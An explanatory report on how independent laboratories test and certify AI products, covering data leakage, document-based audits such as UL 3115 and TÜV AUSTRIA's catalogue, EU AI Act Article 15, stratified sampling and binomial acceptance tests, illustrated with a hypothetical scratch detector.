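# Testing AI products for reliability and security: methods used by independent testing laboratories

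## What independent testing laboratories are and what they test

An independent testing laboratory is an organisation that tests products it neither makes nor sells. Such laboratories have long tested lifts, kettles and pressure vessels, and some now also test products that contain artificial intelligence (AI), such as cameras that inspect goods, face recognition systems, medical software, chatbots, and agents that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The maker or a buyer may pay for the test, and some laboratories work under a public mandate. The laboratories test reliability, which is whether the product does its job under the conditions in which it will be used, and security, which is whether someone can deliberately make it fail.

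*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, describes a hypothetical camera system that photographs painted metal parts during production and sorts them into scratched and intact. The developers collect photographs, label each one, and let a training program adjust the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels, so no programmer has to define what a scratch looks like. They keep some photographs back, run the finished model on those, and count the correct answers. If the result is 99%, another company with the same kind of machine has to decide whether to rely on that number.

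The measured performance can be wrong even when it is reported honestly, usually because of data leakage, where information that the model should not have had gets into training. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to detect pneumonia, using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers split the images at random, 80% for training and 20% for checking. Many patients had more than one X-ray, so some appeared on both sides of the split, and the model could score well by memorizing patients. When the researchers later kept each patient on one side only, performance dropped. The same problem can affect the scratch detector if two photographs of one part land on opposite sides. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found frames from a single video sequence in both the training and the test data.

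Leakage also happens when a developer looks at the test photographs, changes the model and tests again, which slowly fits the model to those photographs. The test data may also fail to represent the conditions in which the system will be used. The auditors' typical findings include systems meant for use all over Europe that developers trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and data sets that used image filters in place of real operating conditions. Developers can make these mistakes in good faith, but a maker with a product to sell has little reason to look for them. An outside laboratory can at least test the system on photographs that the developers have never seen.

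### Who does the testing

The best-known laboratories are certification companies that grew up testing industrial goods, including UL Solutions in the United States, BSI Group in Britain, DEKRA in Germany and TÜV AUSTRIA. UL Solutions has its own requirements document for AI products, UL 3115. TÜV AUSTRIA began its AI work in 2019 with the Johannes Kepler University in Linz and published a catalogue of audit requirements in 2021. According to its service page, auditors go over the catalogue, read the documentation and interview staff, then inspect the machine-learning components and their protection against manipulation. If the product passes, the company issues a certificate, carries out a monitoring audit every year and recertifies the product after three years. It offers this only for supervised learning, in which models are trained on examples with known answers. That includes a scratch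 detector, but not clearly a general chatbot.

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) is a French public institute that tests AI products. It has worked on AI since 2008 and reports more than 1,500 evaluations, in fields that include medicine, defence and autonomous vehicles. It also coordinates part of the technical work of INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security.

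Some younger, smaller firms, such as Resaro in Singapore and PRISM Eval in Paris, evaluate only AI. PRISM Eval concentrates on attacks against language models, the systems behind chatbots.

One company may sell several services, so the type of organisation does not show what work it did. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the Swiss certification company SGS, lists certification of a customer's management system, advice and training, and technical testing of products as separate services. A customer could therefore truthfully say that it had used SGS without having had a product tested.

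### Test, audit, certification and accreditation

To test a product, a laboratory runs it on chosen inputs and records what happens. For example, it might show a detector 500 photographs and record how it classifies each one.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tests, which produce observations under particular conditions, from audits, which must decide whether the collected evidence is adequate for the stated objective and make the limits of that decision explicit. A laboratory can therefore test the detector thoroughly without saying whether 500 photographs were enough. Auditors also use logs, monitoring data and development records as evidence, so they can do a lot of their work without running the detector.

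Certification is a body's written statement that a product or management system meets stated requirements. A management system is the way a company organises its work, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers management systems for AI. A company could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a detector that misses half the scratches, because the certificate covers how the company runs its AI work, not the detector's hit rate.

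Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory or certification body is competent for a stated scope of work, and it covers only that scope. SGS, for example, advertises accredited certification for ISO/IEC 42001 but lists its product testing separately. Schweighofer and colleagues write that their approach belongs to no accredited scheme and is not the official assessment that European law will require, so "certification" in their white paper means a statement of conformity with TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue. They add that the accredited schemes of the time dealt mostly with management practices or single aspects of performance, because the technical questions were still being researched. They expect their own catalogue to satisfy the coming standards.

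### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

A tester of ordinary software starts from a specification. If an invoicing program must add 20% tax to every domestic order, the tester enters an order, calculates the correct total and compares it with the program's. When the program's total is wrong, a programmer can find the faulty line of code.

What a learned scratch detector treats as a scratch depends on thousands or millions of numbers set during training, and reading them one by one tells an engineer very little. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), an earlier paper on which TÜV AUSTRIA's method builds, deals with high-dimensional, data-driven methods that nobody can fully prove to function correctly. It proposes basing trust on statistical tests with randomly selected samples and on a precise definition of the application domain,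 meaning the inputs and operating conditions for which the product is meant to work and how often each occurs.

There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs also face huge numbers of inputs, but testers can sort these into classes that the code handles alike. If a tax rule works for an order of €50, it very probably works for one of €51, and the tester can check the code to make sure. Testers have no such assurance with a learned model, which may misclassify a photograph it previously classified correctly after a slight change in light or in a few pixels carefully chosen by an attacker.

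Often there is no single correct output either. Two experienced inspectors may disagree about whether a faint mark is a scratch. The problem is much worse for a chatbot that answers customers' letters, because a hundred differently worded replies could all be acceptable, while other fluent replies could be wrong in ways only an expert would catch. Software testers call the means of telling right from wrong output a *test oracle*. For many AI products, the laboratory has to build the oracle before it can test anything, using human graders, written marking rules or another AI system, and each of these methods produces some errors.

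### What the laboratory gets to see

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, and they affect what a laboratory can conclude at least as much as its skill does.

With *black-box* access, the laboratory can submit inputs and observe outputs, which is enough to measure how many scratches the detector finds. With *white-box* access, it can also inspect the inside of the model, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate results of a calculation). This makes the work of both attackers and security testers much easier, because they can use the weights to calculate directly which pixels to change. *Outside-the-box* access gives the laboratory information about development and deployment: code, documents, data and the maker's internal test results.

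Having one of these kinds of access does not mean a laboratory has the others. A maker may open its files but keep the weights secret, and a company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model often does not have the weights to give. Black-box access cannot answer some questions, however long the laboratory tests. For example, if frames from one video are in both the training and test sets, the laboratory can find them in the developer's files. With only black-box access, it can notice only that the detector does worse on new photographs than advertised.

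### The model and the product around it

The test object is the component or system that the laboratory tests, identified by version. For the scratch detector, it could be the model alone, which takes a picture and returns a score, or the whole installation, including the camera, the lamp, the threshold above which a score counts as a scratch, and the arm that pushes rejected parts off the belt. A product with a good model can still fail if the camera lens is dusty. Owotogbe and colleagues note that failures can arise from the interaction of several components, which makes it hard to say when testing the model alone is enough.

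LNE's robot facilities show the trade-off between simulated and physical testing. On its simulation platform, LNE can run a computer model of a robot through several million variations of the surroundings, but this evaluates only the algorithm, without the robot's control loop or processing time. On a second platform, the real robot stands in front of a 300-degree screen while motion capture feeds its movements back into the simulation, so the test also reflects its actual computing power and battery life. A third platform has physical obstacles, rough ground, door handles and valves, and a climatic chamber for different temperatures. Simulation covers far more conditions than the physical course but is less realistic, so a result from one platform cannot replace a result from another.

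It is easy to overlook the difference between a chatbot and the language model inside it, because the model is better known. A bank may take a well-known model, add instructions, a filter for forbidden subjects and a search over its own documents, and put the result on its website. Good scores for the model alone are weak evidence that the bank's assistant quotes the right interest rate. If the supplier replaces the model a month later, the laboratory's report no longer describes the product on the website, even though its name is the same. Owotogbe and colleagues presented 128 practitioners with a list of auditing requirements drawn from the literature, and the one requirement the practitioners added concerned this dependence on external components and suppliers.

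### A claim that a test can settle

A claim such as "our detector is robust" is too vague for a laboratory to test. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, an assessment must specify four things before anyone can judge the evidence: what is being assessed, the condition under which it must work, the behaviour to be measured, and the criterion for acceptance. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when Gaussian noise (random speckle) of a stated severity affects the test images.

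For the scratch detector, with invented numbers, a testable claim might run as follows.

| Part of the claim | Scratch detector |
|---|---|
| Test object | Detector version 2.3, with its own camera and lamp |
| Condition | Red and blue parts from machine A, in normal factory lighting |
| Metric | Share of scratches over 2 mm that it finds; share of intact parts that it rejects |
| Acceptance criterion | At least 95% found; at most 2% of intact parts rejected |

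Each row is needed. Without the version number, the maker could change the model and still claim the same result. The stated condition limits what the result covers, so success with speckled images is no evidence that the product can handle fog or blur, and success on red and blue parts is no evidence that it can handle silver ones.

A good score can mislead readers most through the choice of metric. If one part in a hundred has a scratch, a detector that passes every part is right 99% of the time but never finds a scratch. The table therefore gives separate figures for scratches found and false alarms. Schweighofer and colleagues report that auditors have met developers who rely on overall accuracy alone.

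They call the acceptance threshold a *minimum performance requirement*. They derive it from the business case and legal obligations, then refine it by considering what happens when the product errs. A missed scratch on a garden chair costs a refund. On a part whose paint prevents corrosion, the consequences may be worse, so the threshold should be higher. They recommend that the maker set the threshold before development or early in it. A threshold chosen after the results are known can be adjusted to fit them. Some requirements, such as whether a person can step in and stop the system in time, cannot be quantified and need a qualitative judgement.

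Practitioners seem to accept this general approach. In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings of individual requirements were "agree" or "strongly agree". Respondents were rating what an audit should contain, and nobody has yet checked whether audits that follow these requirements work better.

### What the testing standards add

The international bodies ISO and IEC publish a general set of software-testing standards, numbered 29119, that covers concepts, test processes, documentation and techniques for designing tests. In November 2025 they added a technical specification for AI, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), also known as ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. It explains how to apply the existing standards to AI systems, with testers choosing tests based on each system's risks.

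Most of the new material covers things that ordinary software does not have. ISO/IEC's final draft of Part 2 includes special types of test for data quality and AI models, and special measures of coverage, meaning how much of a system the tests have exercised. It also contains a worked risk assessment. An overview for every kind of AI system can hardly supply the pass mark for a scratch detector, which still has to come from the maker's risk analysis, a regulator, or a laboratory's own catalogue.

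The parts that would help most with chatbots and attacks are not finished:

- **Part 3**, on verification and validation, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC (2025) referred its first draft back to the committee in October 2025. A second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, reached the stage of formal approval on 6 February 2026, and was still on sale as a draft in August.
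- **Part 7** gives guidance on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* entered the work programme in April 2025, and the German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still had it at that early stage in August 2026.
- **Part 8** deals with systems that take text and generate text. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* was likewise a registered project in June 2026, with a working group's draft behind it.

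SGS already offers testing "aligned with ISO/IEC 42119", including red teaming and chatbot tests, but notes that the relevant parts of the standard are still under development. For now, customers should ask which part the laboratory followed and how it tested where no part was available.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a chain that runs from law to standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and finally certification. A law may require fairness, for instance, but a certifier needs a written method for measuring it. If a middle link is missing, two laboratories can certify against the same law after measuring different things.

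### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The most important legal requirement of this kind in Europe is Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It applies to high-risk systems, which include certain uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and AI in products already covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be at an "appropriate" level and to stay consistent for as long as the system is in use. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If they keep learning in use, their developers must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operations. Systems must also resist attacks, including poisoned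 training data, poisoned components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

The article contains no numbers and does not define "appropriate". The Commission's task is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. In terms of the table above, the Act's article supplies the subject of a claim and leaves the condition, metric and criterion to others. European standards should fill in part of the rest. One of them, CEN/CLC's *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, went out for comment as a draft in May 2026.

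Delays in this work are one reason Article 15 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law came into force on 27 July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now sets the start dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

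The Act also does not require every high-risk system to go to an outside laboratory. Under the new regulation, assessment "may require" an officially designated body, and the regulation's list of designation codes for Annex III covers only biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition.

The European rules on high-risk AI probably don't cover the scratch detector. Under the regulation's recitals, an AI system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The recitals exclude systems that serve only the non-safety side of quality control. This excludes a detector that looks for cosmetic flaws in paint, but might not exclude one sold to catch dangerous damage. No European rule on high-risk AI will require a test of the cosmetic detector, so whether an independent laboratory tests it depends on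 whether the maker wants a certificate or a customer insists on one.

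## What laboratories learn from documents alone

Much of what certification companies sell as AI testing is document review, so a manufacturer may be able to get a certificate for its scratch detector without the laboratory ever running it. The manufacturer sends in specifications, risk analyses, descriptions of its data and the results of its own tests, and the laboratory's staff check them against a list of requirements. They can find serious mistakes this way, including some that would be very hard to find by running the product. But they don't measure anything themselves, and certification companies don't always make that clear to people who later see the certificate.

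### UL 3115

On 31 October 2025 UL Solutions published UL 3115, its requirements for the safety of AI-based products. UL 3115 is an Outline of Investigation, the company's term for criteria it writes itself when a technology has no established UL standard. The company can revise an outline quickly, and products that meet one may carry the UL Mark. According to *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, the outline applies to products as different as circuit breakers, heating controls, object recognition systems and customer service chatbots. It supplements the standards for each kind of product. The requirements fall into three groups: technical (such as robustness and risk management), ethical (such as fairness and privacy) and governance (such as documentation and life cycle management).

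When UL Solutions (2025) launched the certification service, it promised "testing and assessments" of robustness, reliability and seven other properties. It issued the first two certificates in March 2026. One went to Qcells for an AI agent in its energy management system for data centres, which forecasts power generation, grid conditions and demand, coordinates on-site equipment and advises the operators. The other went to Omniconn for Platform 4.0, which monitors and controls building systems such as cooling. UL Solutions (2026) announced both certifications under the name "AI Safety Testing Service" and wrote that the assessments had confirmed the systems' robustness and reliability. A reader would naturally take this to mean that UL Solutions had tested how the products behave, for example by giving the Qcells agent a bad demand forecast and observing its response.

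Two months later the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, described the service differently in *Building Trust in AI* (2026), an interview on UL Solutions' website. He said that UL Solutions was for now providing the service "entirely through document review" and did no physical testing. Customers send in documents showing how they built their systems. Later in the interview, when asked to explain "evidence-based evaluation", Slone said that "we test how a system responds under different conditions".

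These two answers are hard to reconcile. In the second, Slone may have been describing evaluation in general, or tests that makers run and UL Solutions then reads about. The first answer deserves more weight because it is more specific and deals with what the company was doing. Slone did not say how the company had assessed Qcells and Omniconn, but UL Solutions is unlikely to have run those products in March and stopped running products by May.

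UL Solutions' service page, as it stood in June 2026, is also consistent with document review. The company first agrees on the scope and intended use with the customer. Its staff then look at the user interface, including any way for a person to override the system, and at the customer's quality and risk management. In the "design and testing assessment" step, they "review design and testing evidence". Staff may well try out the product while looking at the interface, but none of the steps includes measuring how often the product is wrong. The company does not appear to have announced a change since June.

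The two certificates are therefore best read as judgements that the makers' documents met UL 3115. Slone cautioned that a certificate covers one version and one use case at a particular time, and does not mean that the technology is free of risk. The March announcement gave no error rates or test conditions for either product, so a data centre operator cannot tell from it how reliable the Qcells agent is, or who measured its reliability.

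### What auditors find in the files

The audit catalogue of TÜV AUSTRIA gives a much better idea of what auditors can find by reading a maker's files thoroughly. Its auditors also interview staff and require a statistical test on independently sampled data, but an auditor could find most of the typical mistakes that Schweighofer and colleagues report by reading documents alone. The catalogue has three parts, covering secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part is the core, and its 13 sections follow a product from the first idea to its operation and user guides.

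Some projects go wrong before anyone collects data. Auditors have seen unrealistic goals, unclear business cases, and tasks that an expert could have solved with a few simple rules. In the risk analysis, developers forget that users may try to manipulate the system, underestimate the damage from wrong predictions, or fail to check how the EU AI Act classifies their product. Running the product might not reveal that last mistake. A poor risk analysis also undermines later tests, because the minimum performance requirement is supposed to follow from it.

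In the next sections, on the application domain and the data, auditors find the geographical gaps already described and definitions that omit technical details of how the data were recorded. For example, the maker of a scratch detector might not state the camera's resolution or exposure time, so a buyer with a different camera can't tell whether the advertised 99% applies. Auditors also find data sets full of duplicates.

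Developers often cannot explain why they used a deep neural network (a large model with many layers of calculation) when a simpler method might have been enough. Some test sets are too small to support any confident conclusion, which an auditor can see from the test set size given in the test report.

Developers also misjudge their own results. They concentrate on the cases that came out as they expected and pass over those where the model did badly. Sometimes their own analysis of unusual inputs points to a systematic weakness, but they ignore it because the overall score seems good enough. An outside tester with 500 randomly chosen photographs might see only two or three such inputs and attribute the failures to bad luck, while the developer's file already contains the explanation. Some developers rely too much on explainability methods, which estimate which parts of an input influenced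 an answer. If the method highlights the middle of an object, they conclude that the model has understood it.

Once a product is in operation, its makers may not notice that its inputs have changed, or that the same inputs now call for different answers. Some keep no record of when the product switched to its fallback procedure, so nobody can trace the errors behind the switch. Others never test their input filters separately from the model. A typical fault in the documentation itself is a missing change history, which makes it hard to know which version of the product a page describes.

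Schweighofer and colleagues do not say how often each mistake occurred, or in how many audits, so their list does not show how common the mistakes are. It is good evidence that they happen, even among makers who wanted a certificate and presumably prepared for the audit, although TÜV AUSTRIA has an interest in showing that its audits find problems.

### Data leakage

Reading the documents helps more with data leakage than with any other mistake, because rerunning the same test only gives the same inflated score. Schweighofer and colleagues distinguish leakage that occurs while developers collect data from leakage that occurs while they prepare it for training.

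The simplest cause is duplicate pictures, with one copy in the training data and another in the test data. An auditor who has the files can find exact copies by computer in minutes. Near-copies, such as two video frames a tenth of a second apart, take more work to find.

*Target leakage* means that the training data include the answer, or a close stand-in for it. Suppose a field in the factory's records shows whether a part went to repainting. Since mostly scratched parts go to repainting, a model that gets this field along with the photograph will score very well in the test. On the production line, the field is still empty when the detector has to decide, so the model performs far worse. Anyone who reads the list of inputs and checks when each one becomes available will easily spot the mistake.

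The first version of the pneumonia study had *group leakage*, meaning that different X-rays of the same patient landed on both sides of the split. The data set had about 3.6 X-rays per patient. If a patient has four, and each has an 80% chance of going into training, then for any one on the checking side, the chance that the other three are there too is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. So for more than 99% of the X-rays on the checking side from such patients, the model had already trained on another X-ray of the same patient.

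An auditor can see this problem just from knowing that the researchers split the images at random and that many patients had several images. Developers write down facts like these without suspecting that anything is wrong.

Developers can also create a false clue by collecting each class of data from a different place. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies birds by their calls. If one species' recordings come from a source that compresses audio files and another's from a source that does not, the model may learn to tell the file formats apart. The test recordings contain the same clue, so the score is high until all the recordings come from one microphone. The same would happen to a scratch detector if the workshop photographed scratched parts with a phone and intact ones with the line camera.

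Leakage during preparation is less intuitive because each step looks harmless. It typically happens when developers process the whole data set before splitting it. They may scale all values by an average that includes the test data, or choose the most useful features by looking at every example.

Choosing features this way can make worthless data look useful. Suppose there are 20 parts, 10 scratched and 10 intact, and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements that are as unrelated to scratches as coin tosses. By luck, about 21 of those measurements will agree with the correct labels on at least 15 of the 20 parts. A developer who picks these 21 and then splits the parts into training and test halves will find them right on about three quarters of the test parts or more. If the developer had split the parts first and chosen the measurements using only the training half, they would have been right on about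 half of the test parts. The difference comes from the order of the two steps, which an auditor can see in the code or in a good description of it.

*Temporal leakage* occurs when a model is trained on data from after the dates it has to predict. If developers split several years of share prices at random, for example, the training data will contain prices from after the dates in the test, which the model won't have in actual use. The usual remedy is to train on older data and test on the newest. A related mistake is to train and test with information that users won't have, such as the number of people in a household for a model that predicts energy consumption.

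Auditors cannot detect all leakage from documents alone. Schweighofer and colleagues write that leakage can be extremely difficult to detect, and they recommend checks on the data itself. One is to look for features that are unusually closely related to the answer. Another is to train a model on one feature at a time and see whether any of them gives a very high score. An auditor who has only a written summary cannot run either check.

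### Certifying a product or a company

Documents are also the main evidence for certifying an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but auditors use them to check the company's processes and responsibilities, not a specific version of an AI product. TÜV NORD, a German certification company, states that its ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary and does not replace any assessment that an individual AI system may need.

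Product certificates and management system certificates are easy to confuse, partly because product reviews include many questions about management. UL 3115 has a group of governance requirements, so some of the same documents could serve for both certificates. A rule that developers must keep each patient's X-rays together is good evidence about the company, but somebody has to look at a product's data to learn whether its developers followed the rule.

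According to usd's *A5* (2026), a summary from a security consultancy, the German Federal Office for Information Security published a draft framework for such audits in July 2026 and invited comments until the end of August. The framework, called the AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture (A5), contains criteria and a method for auditing against them. The method follows C5, the agency's existing scheme for cloud services, and builds on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for reports on matters other than past financial statements.

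The first set of A5 criteria is a baseline module that does not depend on the technology or the application. It can therefore be used for almost any AI system, but it cannot contain an error limit for scratch detectors or chatbots, so someone still has to decide what is good enough for the use in question. In its earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the agency warned that an AI service with an audit report does not necessarily have the robustness, performance or data quality that a given application needs. Customers have to read the report, evaluate the risk themselves and bear the risk that remains.

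### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), proposes a procedure in which outside assessors examine both how an organisation built an AI system and what resulted. It has four parts: a table of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a grading table and a template for the final report. The roles include people who use the system and people affected by its decisions, as well as managers and developers.

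The assessors also collect data, code, models and documents. They grade the process and the outcome separately at every stage, from the original purpose to monitoring, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system gets one of four overall grades, the first of which is for systems the assessors did not have enough access to evaluate. This grade is sensible because without it, a company that hands over little might look better than one that hands over everything.

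Two members of the team tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already shut down, and the other was a tool for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They learned that managers at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The developers had not consulted the future users properly, and one designer spoke of "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

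Few companies would put the first of these findings in a document for an auditor, so the interviews added something the files probably would not have contained. But the interviews were also limited, because staff had changed in both projects and people struggled to remember work from long before.

The trial tested only half of the procedure, though. Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance figures or documentation from either system, so the trial does not show whether the grading of outcomes works. They also used what they learned from the first system to design the grading table, then applied the table to that same system. Six outside experts thought the procedure was usable, but they judged it after a ten-minute presentation. One found it too general, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. Kim and colleagues call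 the evidence exploratory. They did not compare their procedure with any other, so the trial cannot show whether it finds more problems than an experienced auditor would without it.

### How far to rely on the maker's evidence

The best argument for document review is that it can reveal why a product falls short. Running the scratch detector may show that it finds 85% of scratches instead of 99%. A reviewer who reads the files may see that this is because the developers split the photographs at random, and can tell them how to fix it. Document review can also start before the product is finished, when mistakes are cheaper to correct, and it covers matters such as fallback plans and responsibilities that hardly show up in a product's outputs.

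The argument against relying on documents alone is that the maker supplies the evidence. A dishonest maker can leave out a bad test result, and even an honest one may describe what its developers intended when a programming error caused something else to happen. If the maker writes that all photographs of one part stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data, a reviewer who sees only that sentence will accept it. The file will also omit problems the maker never looked for, and the reviewer will miss them too unless they notice the gap.

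*TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (2026), an article in the German trade magazine manage it, reports on a survey by the TÜV certification companies in which 55% of respondents trusted independent testing organisations to check AI reliably, while only 6% trusted the makers to do so. Yet when a laboratory reviews only documents, it bases its judgement on the maker's own measurements. The TÜV companies will begin regular operation of a joint AI certification programme in 2027. Customers can choose its three modules separately, and the evidence required depends on the application and its risk. Two products certified under the programme could therefore have been checked to quite different extents, so a buyer should ask which modules the maker chose.

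A laboratory can make document review much stronger by asking for original material instead of summaries. If the maker provides the program that split the data and the lists of part numbers on each side of the split, an auditor can compare the lists directly instead of relying on the maker's account. The maker could still falsify the lists, but an honest mistake would be easier to catch.

Even then, the auditor can reject the maker's figure much more easily than confirm it. If the same parts appear on both lists, the advertised 99% is no longer good evidence of the detector's accuracy. If the lists share no parts and the rest of the file is in order, the 99% is more believable, but it is still the maker's own measurement, and the only way to check it is to run the detector on parts the maker did not choose.

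## Measuring performance on sampled test data

To check the maker's 99% figure, a laboratory chooses parts itself, runs the detector on them and counts the mistakes. Most of the work is in deciding which parts to choose and how many, and in estimating how much of the result could be due to chance. TÜV AUSTRIA's method requires a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, freshly drawn test data and a statistical test.

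### Defining the application domain

Schweighofer and colleagues ask for a definition in three parts. For the scratch detector, with some invented details, it might read:

- How the inputs arise: machine A produces painted metal parts at several sites in Austria, and a camera photographs each one.
- Technical limits: the permitted sizes and colours of the parts, the camera's resolution and exposure time, and the lighting.
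- How to sample: at randomly chosen times over four weeks, covering every site and shift, take the next part off the line.

Another company with the same machine can tell from the technical limits whether it can use the detector at all. It also needs the sampling instructions to know what the accuracy figure means for its own production, because they determine how often each kind of part appears in the test. According to *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, the definition should be clear enough that engineers who know the field but did not develop the product understand it the same way.

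### Random and stratified samples

Suppose a machine makes 80% blue parts and 20% red ones. If the laboratory takes a simple random sample of all the parts, about 80% of the sample will be blue. If it stratifies the sample by colour, it picks equal numbers of blue and red parts. Schweighofer and colleagues show that an accuracy of 80% means different things in these two samples. In the random sample, a detector could reach 80% by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. In the stratified sample, a detector that gets every blue part right must also get 60% of the red ones right to reach 80%.

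The same two detectors score as follows under each strategy:

| Detector | Random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| All blue parts right, no red parts right | 80% | 50% |
| All blue parts right, 60% of red parts right | 92% | 80% |

An overall accuracy figure such as 80% doesn't show how well a product recognises each class of object. The figure also depends on the mix of classes in the test data, so two honest laboratories can report different accuracies for the same product. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting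 their separate results for cats and dogs by the German ratio.

Random sampling suits a buyer who wants to know how many mistakes to expect in production. Stratified sampling measures rare groups more precisely, since 200 randomly chosen parts include only about 40 red ones, while a stratified sample of the same size has 100. A laboratory can get most of both benefits by stratifying, reporting each colour separately, and combining the two results weighted by each colour's share of production. If red parts matter in their own right, the maker should set a separate requirement for them.

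Most application domains are more complex than one with two colours. A driverless train, for example, encounters combinations of weather, signals, crossings and people near the track, and many of these conditions depend on one another. Wiesbrock proposes listing the conditions in a structured model, with their frequencies and dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. A program then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers sample their cases from this distribution. The model lets others see and correct the assumptions, but the frequencies still have to come from measurements or expert estimates.

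### Setting the requirements

In ordinary engineering, a risk analysis usually takes the probability of a failure as given. For learned models, *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* instead uses the risk analysis to set the maximum acceptable probability of failure, which becomes the minimum performance requirement.

Suppose a manufacturer needs to set error limits for a detector that finds scratched parts. Its factory produces 100,000 parts a month, of which 1,000 are scratched. The customer tolerates 50 scratched parts a month, so the detector may miss at most 5% of the scratched parts. The factory's inspectors have time to recheck about 2,000 wrongly rejected parts a month, so the detector may reject at most 2% of the 99,000 intact parts.

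A laboratory can calculate whether a product meets these limits, but not how many scratched parts a customer should tolerate. In TÜV NORD's *How do you test AI?* (2022), Vasilios Danos, who worked on tests for self-driving cars at the testing company TÜViT, similarly said that a test can determine how likely the AI is to get things wrong, and the authorities then have to decide whether that risk is tolerable.

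### Drawing fresh data

The laboratory should draw the test data after the maker has finished training the model. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* calls it a fallacy to think that testing every scratch detector on the market with one excellent set of photographs would be fairer and cheaper. Researchers use fixed public data sets to compare training methods, but when a certificate depends on a fixed set, makers have a commercial motive to use information about it in training, and nobody can rule out this form of data leakage. A laboratory that shows a maker the photographs its detector got wrong should therefore not use them in the next test.

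The samples also have to be independent. If the laboratory photographs 20 parts ten times each, it has 200 photographs but far fewer than 200 independent results, because a detector that misses a scratch in one photograph will probably miss it in the other nine. The same problem arises in a weaker form if all the parts come from a single shift with a dirty lamp.

When a defect is rare, a random sample contains too few examples to measure how often the detector finds it. If 1% of parts are scratched, a random sample of 200 contains only about two scratched parts. The laboratory therefore has to sample scratched and intact parts separately, and people have to find the scratched ones by inspecting a large number of parts. If the laboratory took them from the detector's own reject bin, the sample would contain none of the scratches that the detector misses.

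### The binomial test

Suppose the requirement is an accuracy above 90%, and the detector classifies 94 of 100 randomly sampled parts correctly. The observed accuracy is 94%, but the true accuracy, the share it would get right over the whole application domain, is unknown. It could be 90% or lower if the sample happened to contain an unusually high share of parts that the detector classifies correctly.

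The laboratory tests two hypotheses about the true accuracy:

- Null hypothesis: the true accuracy is at most 90%.
- Alternative hypothesis: the true accuracy is above 90%.

Schweighofer and colleagues use the symbol for observed accuracy in both, which must be a mistake, because showing that 94% is more than 90% doesn't require a statistical test.

The laboratory first assumes that the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the most favourable case in which the product still falls short. It then calculates the probability of getting at least 94 right out of 100. If each part is an independent trial, the probability of exactly *k* correct answers out of *n* is

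C(*n*, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* parts out of *n*. The sum for *k* from 94 to 100 is 0.117. This is the *p-value*. A detector that is only 90% accurate would do this well about one time in nine. Before the test, the laboratory chose a *significance level*, the largest p-value it accepts as a pass, and the usual choice is 5%. Since 0.117 is larger, the detector fails.

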